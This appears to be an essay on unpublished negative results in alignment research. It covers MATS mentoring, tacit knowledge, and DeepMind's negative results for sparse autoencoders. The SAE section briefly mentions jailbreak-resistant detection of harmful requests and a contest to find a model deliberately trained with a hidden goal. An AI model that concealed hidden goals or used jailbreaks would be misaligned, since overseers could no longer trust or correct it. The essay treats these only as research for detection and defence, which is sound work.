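Franco and colleagues also classified 26 detailed replies from researchers who hadn't written up null results. Fifteen had dropped the project because they thought a null result couldn't be published, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given the project lower priority and turned to other work. Two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

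Leaving failed results unpublished can also mislead newcomers. Suppose 20 teams independently test a method that has no effect, each using a test with a 5% false positive rate. The chance that at least one team sees an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only the teams that see an effect publish, newcomers will find only encouraging papers and will have good reason to try the method again.

A later study of the same program gives a smaller figure. For their draft *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023) surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. They also followed applicants whom TESS had turned down but who collected data another way, usually from cheaper and less representative samples.

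| | TESS studies, 2002–2012 (Franco and colleagues) | TESS studies, 2012–2018 (Moniz and colleagues) | Rejected by TESS but carried out anyway, 2012–2018 (Moniz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null results never written up | 65% | 28% | 41% |
| Null results published | about 20% | 46% | 36% |
| Strong or significant results published | about 60% | 75% | 57% |

The two studies aren't fully comparable, because the later one asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached statistical significance and had no category for mixed results. The final version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, appeared in 2025 and likewise concluded that researchers still left null results unwritten, but much less often than in the previous decade. The draft suggests that the first study's publicity and the wider open science movement both contributed to the decline.

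Neither the 65% nor the 28% figure can be applied to alignment research. The unwritten share fell by more than half within one program in about a decade, so it depends on the habits of a field at a particular time. TESS also accepted only experiments with a stated hypothesis and enough participants to detect an effect, whereas an alignment project may change its question twice in three months and never reach a clear yes or no. Alignment researchers can post a failure on a forum the same day, without a journal, which should make the unwritten share smaller. Secrecy and fear of misuse, which hardly arise in a survey about political attitudes, should make it larger, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

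### The same count for a fellowship cohort

A program like MATS could produce a comparable figure for its own fellows. As with a count of repeated projects, the organizers would need to start from a complete list of projects. They would need to make the list as soon as fellows have mentors, and note what each project is meant to find out. The research plans that fellows submit midway would come too late, since Garrett and colleagues had dropped two projects within three weeks.

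Two years later, judges who didn't know which projects had led to publications would classify each project as having worked, given mixed results, failed, or stopped without an answer. Other people would then look for a paper, forum post or public poster from each project, and ask both the fellow and the mentor about any project for which they found nothing. A host organization that wouldn't discuss a project could still report its category.

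Surveying one cohort would give only a rough answer. Suppose 120 fellows each did one project and 22% of the projects failed, as in the first TESS study, for a total of about 26 failures. If the fellows had left 65% of those unwritten, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, so surveying four cohorts would be much better. The organizers would also have to follow up with fellows who didn't reply, because those whose projects failed may be the least eager to answer.

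The count would include fellows' own failures but not the experiments that laboratory staff abandoned before the fellows arrived. To count those too, a laboratory would have to keep the same kind of list for its internal projects and show at least the totals to someone outside.

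## How do mentors pass on what has failed, and where does it get lost?

Fellows who can't read about a failed experiment have to hear about it from someone, usually their mentor. In one invented example, a mentor spent two months in 2024 trying to make a language model more honest by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The model became more honest in short exchanges, but the effect faded in long conversations, and the mentor never published the results. A fellow who joins the mentor's stream two years later could learn about the experiment in several ways, some of which pass on much less than the mentor knows.

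### The choice of projects

The mentor might not offer the project. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023-24 cohort, mentors most commonly "shaped" their fellows' projects, and some assigned a topic or presented a list. A fellow who picks from such a list won't repeat the honesty experiment, but also won't learn that it was tried, and could propose it at their next job. Some mentors tell applicants what to avoid, as Nanda does for some work on sparse autoencoders.

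Fellows who choose their own projects need to hear more about what has failed. The 2026 MATS fellow who learned about competing projects over dinner was on a team that spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small trial experiments. By this fellow's account, most other teams looked at one or two projects for at most two weeks and then started on one. A long exploration gives fellows more chances to suggest something a mentor has seen fail, and the mentor more chances to say so before anyone has put much work into it.

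### The weekly meeting

The 2026 team's week led up to a meeting on Thursday morning. The fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present their latest experiments, discuss the results with their mentors and plan the next week. Many experiments ended at these meetings, and some came back in another form.

A meeting like this can pass on both a failure and its reason, because the mentor is reacting to a particular result. If a fellow shows a graph in which honesty declines over a conversation, the mentor may recognize the pattern and explain which model they used and what they ruled out. By then the fellow has already lost a day or a week to the experiment. That is much better than losing a whole program, but the mentor could have prevented it by remembering sooner.

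The mentor also has to find out that something is wrong. MATS has noted that fellows can be reluctant to tell mentors about problems, because mentors also evaluate them for the next stage. Research managers help. One mentor in the winter 2023-24 cohort said the manager's check-ins brought up small problems that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all. But a manager may not recognize that an idea has failed before, and 40% of the mentors who worked with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience.

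Mentors also have limited time. The median fellow in that cohort estimated that their mentors spent two hours a week communicating with them. Fellows can also lose track of their own failures. The 2026 fellow repeated earlier mistakes when setting up several experiments, and regretted not keeping a log of them.

### Other fellows

A cohort knows about more areas than one mentor does. The 2026 fellow set out to meet everyone working in person in Berkeley. For any AI safety paper, the fellow could usually find an author on the program's Slack workspace. Fellows with that access can ask what the paper left out. In the winter 2023-24 survey, the median fellow gained five professional contacts and five potential collaborators. Thirty-eight percent of fellows rated mentorship the most valuable part of the program, and half of the others chose their peers.

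However, the dinner conversations that steered the 2026 fellow away from two projects were about work in progress. Fellows often know what their friends are about to publish, but they are less likely to know about projects that someone abandoned in 2023, before many fellows had entered the field.

### Why talking can work where writing fails

The best-known evidence for the value of personal contact comes from physics. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examined how knowledge of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, spread between laboratories. According to Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, as quoted in *Collins*, an online overview of his work, no scientist built the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and nobody succeeded when their informant was a "middle man" who hadn't built one.

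Collins described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how long the wires should be, naturally put the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. The lead was too long, so its inductance (opposition to changes in current) was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

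A physicist whose laser failed because an electrical lead was too long had a real negative result and might reasonably have blamed the design. Someone who had built a working laser could have shown them that the fault was in the setup. A fellow with a failed experiment needs the same kind of help, preferably from a person who has done similar work. A mentor who has only heard that the honesty experiment failed is like the middle man who had never built a working laser.

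Collins calls this tacit knowledge. A referee suggested the term for his 1974 paper, and Collins has said that his idea was rather different from Polanyi's. Some of this knowledge can stop being tacit. Once people realize that the length of the lead matters, they can write that down.

In a later case, Western groups couldn't repeat measurements that Russian physicists had made on sapphire crystals. The Russians' techniques included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, in a way too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded only after visiting Moscow and hosting a member of the Moscow team.

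Both cases involve laboratory hardware. Alignment researchers can share their code and data, which leave fewer details hidden than a circuit diagram does. But a flawed alignment experiment can be harder to notice than a laser that doesn't work, because it can still produce a plausible graph. The physics cases are good evidence that written instructions can leave out something essential, but they can't show how often this happens in alignment research.

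### Learning to find the objections

Fellows can avoid some old mistakes without hearing about them if they learn to find the problems themselves. Wentworth tried to teach this skill in his 2022 MATS stream.

In one of his exercises, the alignment game tree, someone proposes a plan, someone else describes a way it could fail, and the group looks for a repair. Each plan can fail in several ways and each failure can have several repairs, so the discussion branches like the tree of possible moves in a game. For example, a group might start with a plan to train one AI to report flaws in another AI's plans. Someone objects that both AIs might have the same blind spots. The group could train the two AIs on different data, but people still couldn't tell whether the reports on a very complicated plan were correct. If that objection keeps coming up on other branches, the group has found a problem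 that many plans share.

In the other exercise, fellows learned to imagine an adviser's objections. They spent two days building a mental model of Wentworth, called a "shoulder John", and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. Wentworth gave them intensive feedback for the exercise, but otherwise said little about the content of their ideas. He thought the exercise had significant downsides and that most groups shouldn't copy it.

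Both exercises work best for ideas that people can refute by argument, so they would help less with the honesty experiment. A fellow who had practiced finding objections might think to ask whether the effect lasts, but could find out only by running an experiment or asking someone who had run one.

Wentworth estimated that the program had saved the median participant about three years, meaning that their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He credited the whole program, including arguments within teams and encouragement to change projects, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of the two exercises. He was also judging a small group he had trained himself, with no comparison group, so the figure is unverified.

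When a commenter asked how to apply his ideas to a planned shared house for researchers, Wentworth suggested tracking how often people switch projects or ideas. He thought frequent switching was a reasonable sign of progress when it came from changes in people's understanding, but that it would stop being one if people aimed to switch often. By this measure, a fellow who gives up a good idea because of a bad objection would also appear to be making progress.

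### What the MATS surveys measured

The table sets the gains that fellows reported in winter 2023-24 beside other ratings from the same surveys:

| Question | Who answered | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How good was the mentorship? | Fellows | 8.1 out of 10 |
| How much did breadth of knowledge improve? | Fellows, about themselves | 1.93 points |
| How much did research taste improve? | Fellows, about themselves | 1.35 points |
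| How broad was the fellow's knowledge midway? | Mentors | 6.9 out of 10 |
| How good was the fellow's research taste midway? | Mentors | 7.2 out of 10 |

The previous cohort gave mentors a similar rating, 8 out of 10, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*.

The gains are the differences between fellows' self-ratings at the start and at the end. For breadth, MATS asked fellows how well they understood the agendas of major alignment organizations, and reserved the top score for someone who could pass as a researcher at any of them. A fellow could score well on this without knowing of any abandoned experiments. The question about taste is more relevant, because it covers changing course when a direction is unproductive. A score of 5 meant that fellows could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction.

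Some fellows' self-ratings fell during the program. MATS thought this might be random variation, or that the fellows had realized how much they didn't know, in which case a lower score could be a sign of learning. Mentors' ratings avoid that problem, but mentors gave them only once, so they can't be used to measure improvement.

### Where the knowledge stops

People outside the programs miss most of these conversations. MATS accepted 15% of the 429 people who applied for winter 2023-24. Even within the cohort, remote fellows gained fewer contacts than those who attended in person. A shortage of mentors makes it hard to include more people. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that each senior researcher could supervise only a limited number of juniors well. Many employers also relied on recommendations from people they trusted.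 A newcomer without contacts therefore has trouble getting the information, and also has trouble getting a job where they might learn it. The interviews collected impressions rather than quantitative data, but they covered several kinds of organization.

Mentors can also only pass on what they know. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that newcomers would develop more slowly at organizations with one specific agenda, such as Redwood Research or OpenAI, than at Google DeepMind or the AI safety company Conjecture. He thought researchers at DeepMind and Conjecture disagreed more about alignment. He offered no data, and the organizations may have changed since. Within any program, a mentor who works on monitoring might never have heard about the honesty experiment, even if the person who ran it sits across the hall.

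Sometimes people pass on the conclusion that an idea failed without the reason. A mentor might tell a fellow that adding a vector to a model's activations made it more honest only in short conversations. The fellow tells a friend that the vector didn't work for honesty, and the friend tells someone else that adding vectors to activations doesn't work. A newcomer who hears only this last version has no way to know that a new method for long conversations might change the result.

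Something like this may have happened after MIRI gave up on much of its research. A researcher MIRI had once supported wrote that many people took its pessimism to mean that any similar mathematical work on agents was doomed. The researcher thought MIRI had been badly organized and had paid too little attention to earlier work by others. If so, its failure was weaker evidence against the approach than people assumed. This is one person's impression, but the researcher knew MIRI's work well.

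Wentworth argues that experienced people may struggle to explain a rejection because they often have a lot of evidence from similar cases but no single experiment to point to. He says listeners then mistake an argument that is hard to explain for one that is uncertain. He may be right about some rejections, but a fellow can't tell a well-founded judgment that the mentor can't explain from prejudice.

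### Can mentors pass on mistakes too?

A mentor can be wrong about why something failed, as Radford Neal pointed out in a comment on Wentworth's post. He imagined a newcomer who is told why each of their ideas won't work, until they reach one that nobody has considered. Perhaps one of the earlier objections was mistaken, Neal wrote, and the field needed somebody to notice. He thought a newcomer would find it easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation.

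Wentworth replied that he wasn't proposing this. He gave his fellows little feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. He thought they should practice mainly with peers, whose judgment they would be less afraid to question, and learn to look for flaws in their own plans.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, was more worried about the imaginary advisers. He thought alignment research had probably suffered, on average, because too many people carried a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them toward a crude version of Yudkowsky's way of thinking. He thought the most important part of the exercise might be keeping the adviser separate from one's own thoughts. Wentworth said this was why he had presented the exercise as building a model of someone else. Several times, when he disagreed with a participant, the participant said their mental model of him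 had produced the same objection. He took this as a sign, though not quite direct evidence, that they could predict his view without adopting it.

Wentworth's answers are reasonable for his own stream, but Neal's objection applies more strongly to ordinary mentoring. Most mentors do comment on the content of projects, and their endorsement helps decide who gets an extension. A fellow who thinks a mentor has dismissed an idea too quickly has little to gain by spending three months trying to prove the mentor wrong. Another commenter, GeneSmith, pointed out that talented newcomers would compete to get into a prestigious program, leaving fewer people outside it who had never heard the standard dismissals. GeneSmith accepted that Wentworth's reply to Neal answered this concern for this program.

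People have had a similar argument about MATS as a whole. One critic, discussing a physicist new to the field, wrote that the program pushes newcomers toward "streetlight" research, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. The critic thought fellows soon start worrying about extensions, grant applications and which fashionable topic to pick, and would rather have given the physicist $30,000 a year to think about alignment from scratch.

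A defender answered that even a fairly useless project gives fellows a chance to argue with others and find out whether anyone has good reasons for their priorities, and that fellows can stop doing that kind of work afterward. Another participant, who seems to help run MATS, thought mentors and critical peers were very valuable to people starting out. They still agreed that fellows shouldn't have to compete for grants so early, and wanted some fellows to have a year or two of unconditional funding.

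Neither side had a comparison between MATS fellows and similar people funded to work alone. MATS has acknowledged that it could accidentally steer the whole field if it chose too many mentors with the same style, because it has about 60 fellows in a field it estimated in 2024 at roughly 500 technical researchers. A drawback of the critic's proposal is that a physicist thinking from scratch is more likely to repeat ideas that have already failed, though the physicist might also be more willing to question whether an idea was wrongly dismissed.

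### How far do experienced researchers agree?

If mentors' judgments are reliable, experienced researchers should at least tend to agree about which projects look promising. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* while building a benchmark for AI models. They began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellows. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated these proposals, added some questions of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response to 45 of these questions.

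Ten safety researchers then scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question, scoring its proposals separately before discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so two people who had persuaded each other didn't automatically count as agreeing.

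Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterward. It did so only where researchers said they were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met that standard. When the researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points, agreement reached 83%, but on fewer than 20 comparisons. For their final set of 92 pairs, which included proposals answering different questions, Baig and colleagues kept only clear and confident preferences and estimated agreement at 77%.

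A fellow can therefore infer very little about what a second researcher would think from a mentor's mild preference for one plausible project over another. A confident preference after a discussion is more informative. Fellows would benefit from asking their mentors how sure they are, and from getting a second opinion before dropping an idea they care about.

The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so some were probably newcomers. More senior mentors might agree more. Nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right, and if everyone in the field had absorbed the same mistaken view, as Kulveit feared, they would agree often and still be wrong. The researchers were also predicting the value of new work. A mentor who remembers running the honesty experiment has much better grounds for saying what happened than for guessing which of two untested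 ideas is better.

A newcomer without a mentor might ask a language model instead. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, picked the preferred proposal in 60% of the final pairs, and the others did about as well as chance. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. The most common reason, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% of cases, researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. In 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix that if the other researcher knows the work, but the 9% leaves out cases in which neither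 did.

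## Does publishing a negative result change what newcomers work on?

A published negative result can warn anyone who might try a failed method, not just the few fellows a mentor can reach at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a rare chance to see whether such a warning changes what newcomers work on. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results with SAEs and announced that it would do less research on them. Many newcomers had reason to pay attention, since Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page on his stream.

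### What people hoped SAEs would do

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can read the numbers but don't know what they mean, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a direction (a particular pattern across the whole list), and these directions overlap so that more of them fit.

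An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder converts the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are numbers that the SAE learns in training, and f typically replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z shows how strongly one "feature" is active. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features:

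x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small, on average, over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the largest entries. For one model Korznikov and colleagues studied, the SAEs had 73,728 features for a list of 2,304 activations, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

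An SAE learns features without labels, so researchers inspect the text that activates a feature and guess what it represents. In early work, they found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would give a complete list of a model's concepts, including ones nobody had thought to check for, such as a hidden goal. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the model's activations from few features, so researchers had to hope that the features would also be meaningful.

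Newcomers worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) early. Another participant later recalled that Hoagy Cunningham was working on them at MATS in 2023. Cunningham was first author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) credit that paper with helping to establish the method for today's language models in their survey of 138 SAE studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

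### What DeepMind tested

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the DeepMind team's results in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, SAEs should already do something useful that simpler methods couldn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, even when the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals.

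The simpler method was a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x + b. Training sets the weights from labeled examples, so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. A probe takes little compute, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect. Researchers can also train a probe on SAE features instead of raw activations. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

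The team used 4,046 training examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. The 3,850 test examples came from different sources. Four jailbreaks appeared in the training set, and two others appeared only in the test set. The team also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as by asking the model to count the words in it, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming words. The experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

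The linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt had about a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe using only the single best SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. With around 20 features, SAE probes did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

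Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. The original activations equal the reconstruction plus an error, x = x̂ + e, so a linear probe's score on them includes a term from the error, w·e. A probe given only the reconstruction can't use that term. Losing that term lowered AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the further-trained SAEs.

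The SAEs did help with cleaning the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. The cleanup also helped the linear probes, so the results probably understate how useful the SAEs were.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now, but said they might return to it if someone made progress on the main problems. They did not call SAEs useless or say that everyone should stop studying them, so they treated only the most ambitious hope for SAEs as a dead end. They also relied on other groups' negative results, because they thought no single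 experiment should change anyone's mind very much. They couldn't tell whether their SAEs had learned harmful intent badly or the model has no simple concept of it to learn.

### Do other tests agree?

Subhash and Josh, two MATS fellows in Nanda's stream, ran a broader version of the comparison. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their tests on 113 datasets, with tasks such as guessing whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they picked the best of several ordinary methods, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options led to a better pick. They tried small datasets, datasets with unbalanced classes, datasets with up to half the labels flipped, and test data from a different source. SAE probes gave no advantage in any of these conditions.

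The fellows had hoped SAEs would perform better, and several early results looked good until they compared them with a stronger method. For example, SAE probes that used a whole text, not just its last word, beat ordinary last-word probes on 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. The peer-reviewed version, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), added that SAEs might still be useful for other tasks. The study isn't fully independent support, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan contributed to both projects, but it does show that newcomers can produce a well-supported negative result themselves.

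Korznikov and colleagues, who work mainly at institutions in Moscow, are more independent. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs they tested found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Yet all four captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might have taken as a good sign. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. A hidden goal might rarely be active, so SAEs could miss it.

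They then trained SAEs on real models while fixing some parts at random values or keeping them close to their random starting points. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned something meaningful. The result doesn't prove that normal SAEs learn nothing meaningful, because the rest of each restricted SAE could still learn.

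Simple methods have also outperformed SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one study in which researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. A direction found by subtracting the average activations for one group of texts from those for another scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The researchers applied the two methods at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

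Other results are more favorable to SAEs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and several teams tried to find it. One of the teams with access to an SAE won easily. Some researchers have also disputed particular failures. The DeepMind team had cited poor results for unlearning, in which researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by suppressing the related SAE features. In a later paper, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, researchers suppressed features only when a prompt seemed to call for it, which can avoid unnecessary damage. Another paper is titled *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*.

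### What critics said about the test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent experiment wasn't really a test of SAEs. He argued that it tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not help. If the classifier doesn't generalize better, that counts against interpretability in general for this kind of task. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which features the probe may use, based on their understanding of those features.

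Nanda replied that many disappointments had changed his mind, and that this experiment was just the most vivid. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to linear probes, but the large gap suggested to him that SAEs weren't finding the right concepts. Marks agreed that many of Nanda's reasons were sound, and that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate account of a model should now think much less of them. He had never expected that much, so he had less to reconsider.

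Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from that of the people who labeled the prompts. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then do worse than a probe trained on people's labels. The commenter suggested testing how well SAEs predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse. This is a good objection if the aim is to understand the model, but less so if it is to catch harmful requests.

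A critic made a similar complaint about the fellows' study, which used the same layer of the model for every dataset. The critic noted that some concepts might be easy to find only at other layers. Ordinary probes can make up for this by combining many weak clues, which a probe limited to a few SAE features can't do. Another participant agreed that this favored ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it made much difference.

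A fellow from the 2023 MATS cohort regretted that their team hadn't published its results on simple methods separately. The results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper about something else. The team had tested several of these methods and found that subtracting one group's average activations from another's worked very well for both steering and classification. This approach later beat SAEs at controlling a model's language. The team hadn't tested SAEs, so its results couldn't have shown whether simple methods were better, but publishing them separately might have led people to make that comparison sooner.

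### When did applicants find out?

These are the main dates:

- In mid-2024, by MATS's later account, Nanda began to grow more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models as fully as possible.
- For its winter 2025 cohort, MATS reduced the share of interpretability projects. Its winter cohorts now start in January, so it probably made this decision in 2024.
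- In February 2025, Nanda told applicants for the summer cohort that he was less excited about SAEs than before and didn't expect them to solve everything. He had mostly wanted SAE projects in earlier rounds. He was still willing to supervise them, especially ones that measured or fixed basic problems. The fellows' paper on 113 datasets dates from the same month.
- In March 2025, the DeepMind team published its negative results. Nanda was discussing them in public by March 27, the date of his talk *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025).
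- In August 2025, he told the next applicants that SAEs were a useful tool but that people could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. He advised starting with the obvious approach.
- Around December 1, 2025, the team explained its wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).
- On December 19, 2025, the company released a new set of ready-made SAEs, as announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

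Nanda posted his February advice on a public forum, where anyone, not only applicants, could read it. But applicants heard his conclusion before they could see his team's main evidence. When applications closed on February 28, people choosing a problem for their application couldn't yet read about the harmful-intent experiment. Nanda did give them other reasons. For instance, standard automated measures of interpretability gave worryingly high scores to SAEs trained on random, untrained models.

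People already working with him could find out earliest. Kantamneni and Engels knew that SAE probes were doing badly because they had run the tests. Someone starting an SAE project elsewhere in late 2024 would have had less reason to worry, since even the two fellows' first public post was considerably more positive than their later paper. The delay seems to have been only months, but that is as long as many fellowships.

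The DeepMind team also thought it could have reached its conclusion sooner. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, without knowing how accurate an SAE needed to be. They felt they had learned little about whether the method would work in the first six months after an influential Anthropic paper on SAEs. They learned much more from practical tasks. Even the DeepMind team didn't yet know whether SAEs would work, so newcomers who started SAE projects in that period weren't overlooking a known failure.

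### What newcomers did next

People kept working on SAEs. In its Shallow Review, Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people worked on sparse coding, which covers SAEs and closely related methods, in 2025, and 30 to 60 on the pragmatic style of interpretability that Nanda now prefers. The review's *Sparse Coding* page lists the DeepMind post as a critique and links to 43 pieces of work. Nanda is an author of 12 of them.

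Those numbers are weak evidence of how newcomers responded, because the estimates include experienced researchers and there is no matching figure for the period before the post. Some of the 43 projects must have begun before the post, since papers often come out many months after the research starts. BorisTheBrave, for instance, tested a new type of SAE in the first half of 2025, so the DeepMind post may have appeared before, during or after that test.

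Research on SAEs continued into 2026. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, 66 of them dated 2026. They warn against reading this as growth, because they dated each paper by its published version, so a 2024 preprint could count as 2026. They also don't record which authors were fellows, and many of the papers come from university language-processing groups that may have no connection to alignment programs. So it is unclear how many fellows wrote about SAEs in 2026, or whether the number fell.

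Newcomers may have continued this work because they hadn't heard about the negative result, though that seems unlikely for people who follow alignment forums. LessWrong's moderators recommended the DeepMind post, and one of them praised it for combining negative results with a clear change of plan. Researchers outside that community noticed it too. Korznikov and colleagues cite it, and so does *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026). But a few citations can't show how many people missed the post, and people who write papers about SAEs are more likely to know the literature than someone choosing a first project.

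The other explanation is that people had heard about the negative result and had reasons to continue. They may have agreed with Marks that the experiment tested the wrong thing, or wanted to use SAEs to explore a model rather than for classification. They may also have been following the advice of Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, who had recommended projects that take a known problem with SAEs, work out its cause and check whether a change fixes it. A paper on making SAEs more robust seems to fit that advice. In such cases the negative result may have changed how people worked on SAEs without making them stop.

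Convenience probably matters too. Kantamneni and Engels found that ordinary probes could reveal the same flaws in a dataset as SAEs, but that existing SAE tools made the job considerably easier. Google's *Gemma Scope* now offers ready-made SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. A fellow with 12 weeks might reasonably start with a free tool that works immediately, even after reading that it has limits. The release was consistent with the team's decision, since the team had said it would keep SAEs as one tool among several. But a newcomer who knew only about the release could easily have concluded that DeepMind still considered SAEs a priority.

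The clearest change is in what Nanda offers fellows. His winter 2027 stream emphasizes using whatever method suits the problem, including simply reading a model's written reasoning, and he does less basic science than he used to. Publication can't have caused this, because he was already steering applicants away from SAEs in February 2025, before the post came out. His fellows would probably have moved to other topics even if the team had published nothing.

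To measure the effect of publication itself, someone would have to look at newcomers with other mentors. They could collect interpretability projects from several programs before and after March 2025, and count how many used SAEs and how many of those compared SAEs with a linear probe or another simple method. The share that made such a comparison would be the better measure, because the DeepMind team had asked for harder tests of SAEs, not for people to abandon them.

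## When is repeating a failed project a waste?

How much a fellow should count an idea's past failure against it depends mainly on how good the first test was and whether its result still applies. The probabilities in the short calculation below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for alignment projects.

### How much one failure should count

Take the invented mentor who tried to make a model more honest by adding a vector to its activations. Suppose the idea had a probability p of working before anyone tried it. Suppose also that if it did work, the experiment had a probability s of showing this. Once the experiment has failed, the probability that the idea works is

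p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The numerator is the chance that the idea works but the experiment fails, and the denominator is the chance that the experiment fails for any reason.

Imagine 100 such ideas, of which 20 work, so p is 20%. A strong test that detects 90% of working ideas finds 18 of them. The other 2 fail along with the 80 that don't work, so 2 of the 82 failed ideas, or 2.4%, would work after all. A middling test, with s at 50%, leaves a probability of 11.1%. A weak one, with s at 10%, leaves 18.4%, which is hardly lower than before the test. (The formula assumes that useless ideas never pass. If 10% of them passed by mistake, the figure for the strong test would rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%.)

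A beginner's short project can easily be a weak test of an idea. The MATS fellow who avoided two competing projects in 2026 tried to run four serious experiments at the same time with AI coding assistants. All four had critical logical flaws, because the fellow couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise the assistants.

Large studies can be weak tests too. In 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) explains that his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that turned out to be the main cause of stomach ulcers. Examining more people the same way wouldn't have helped.

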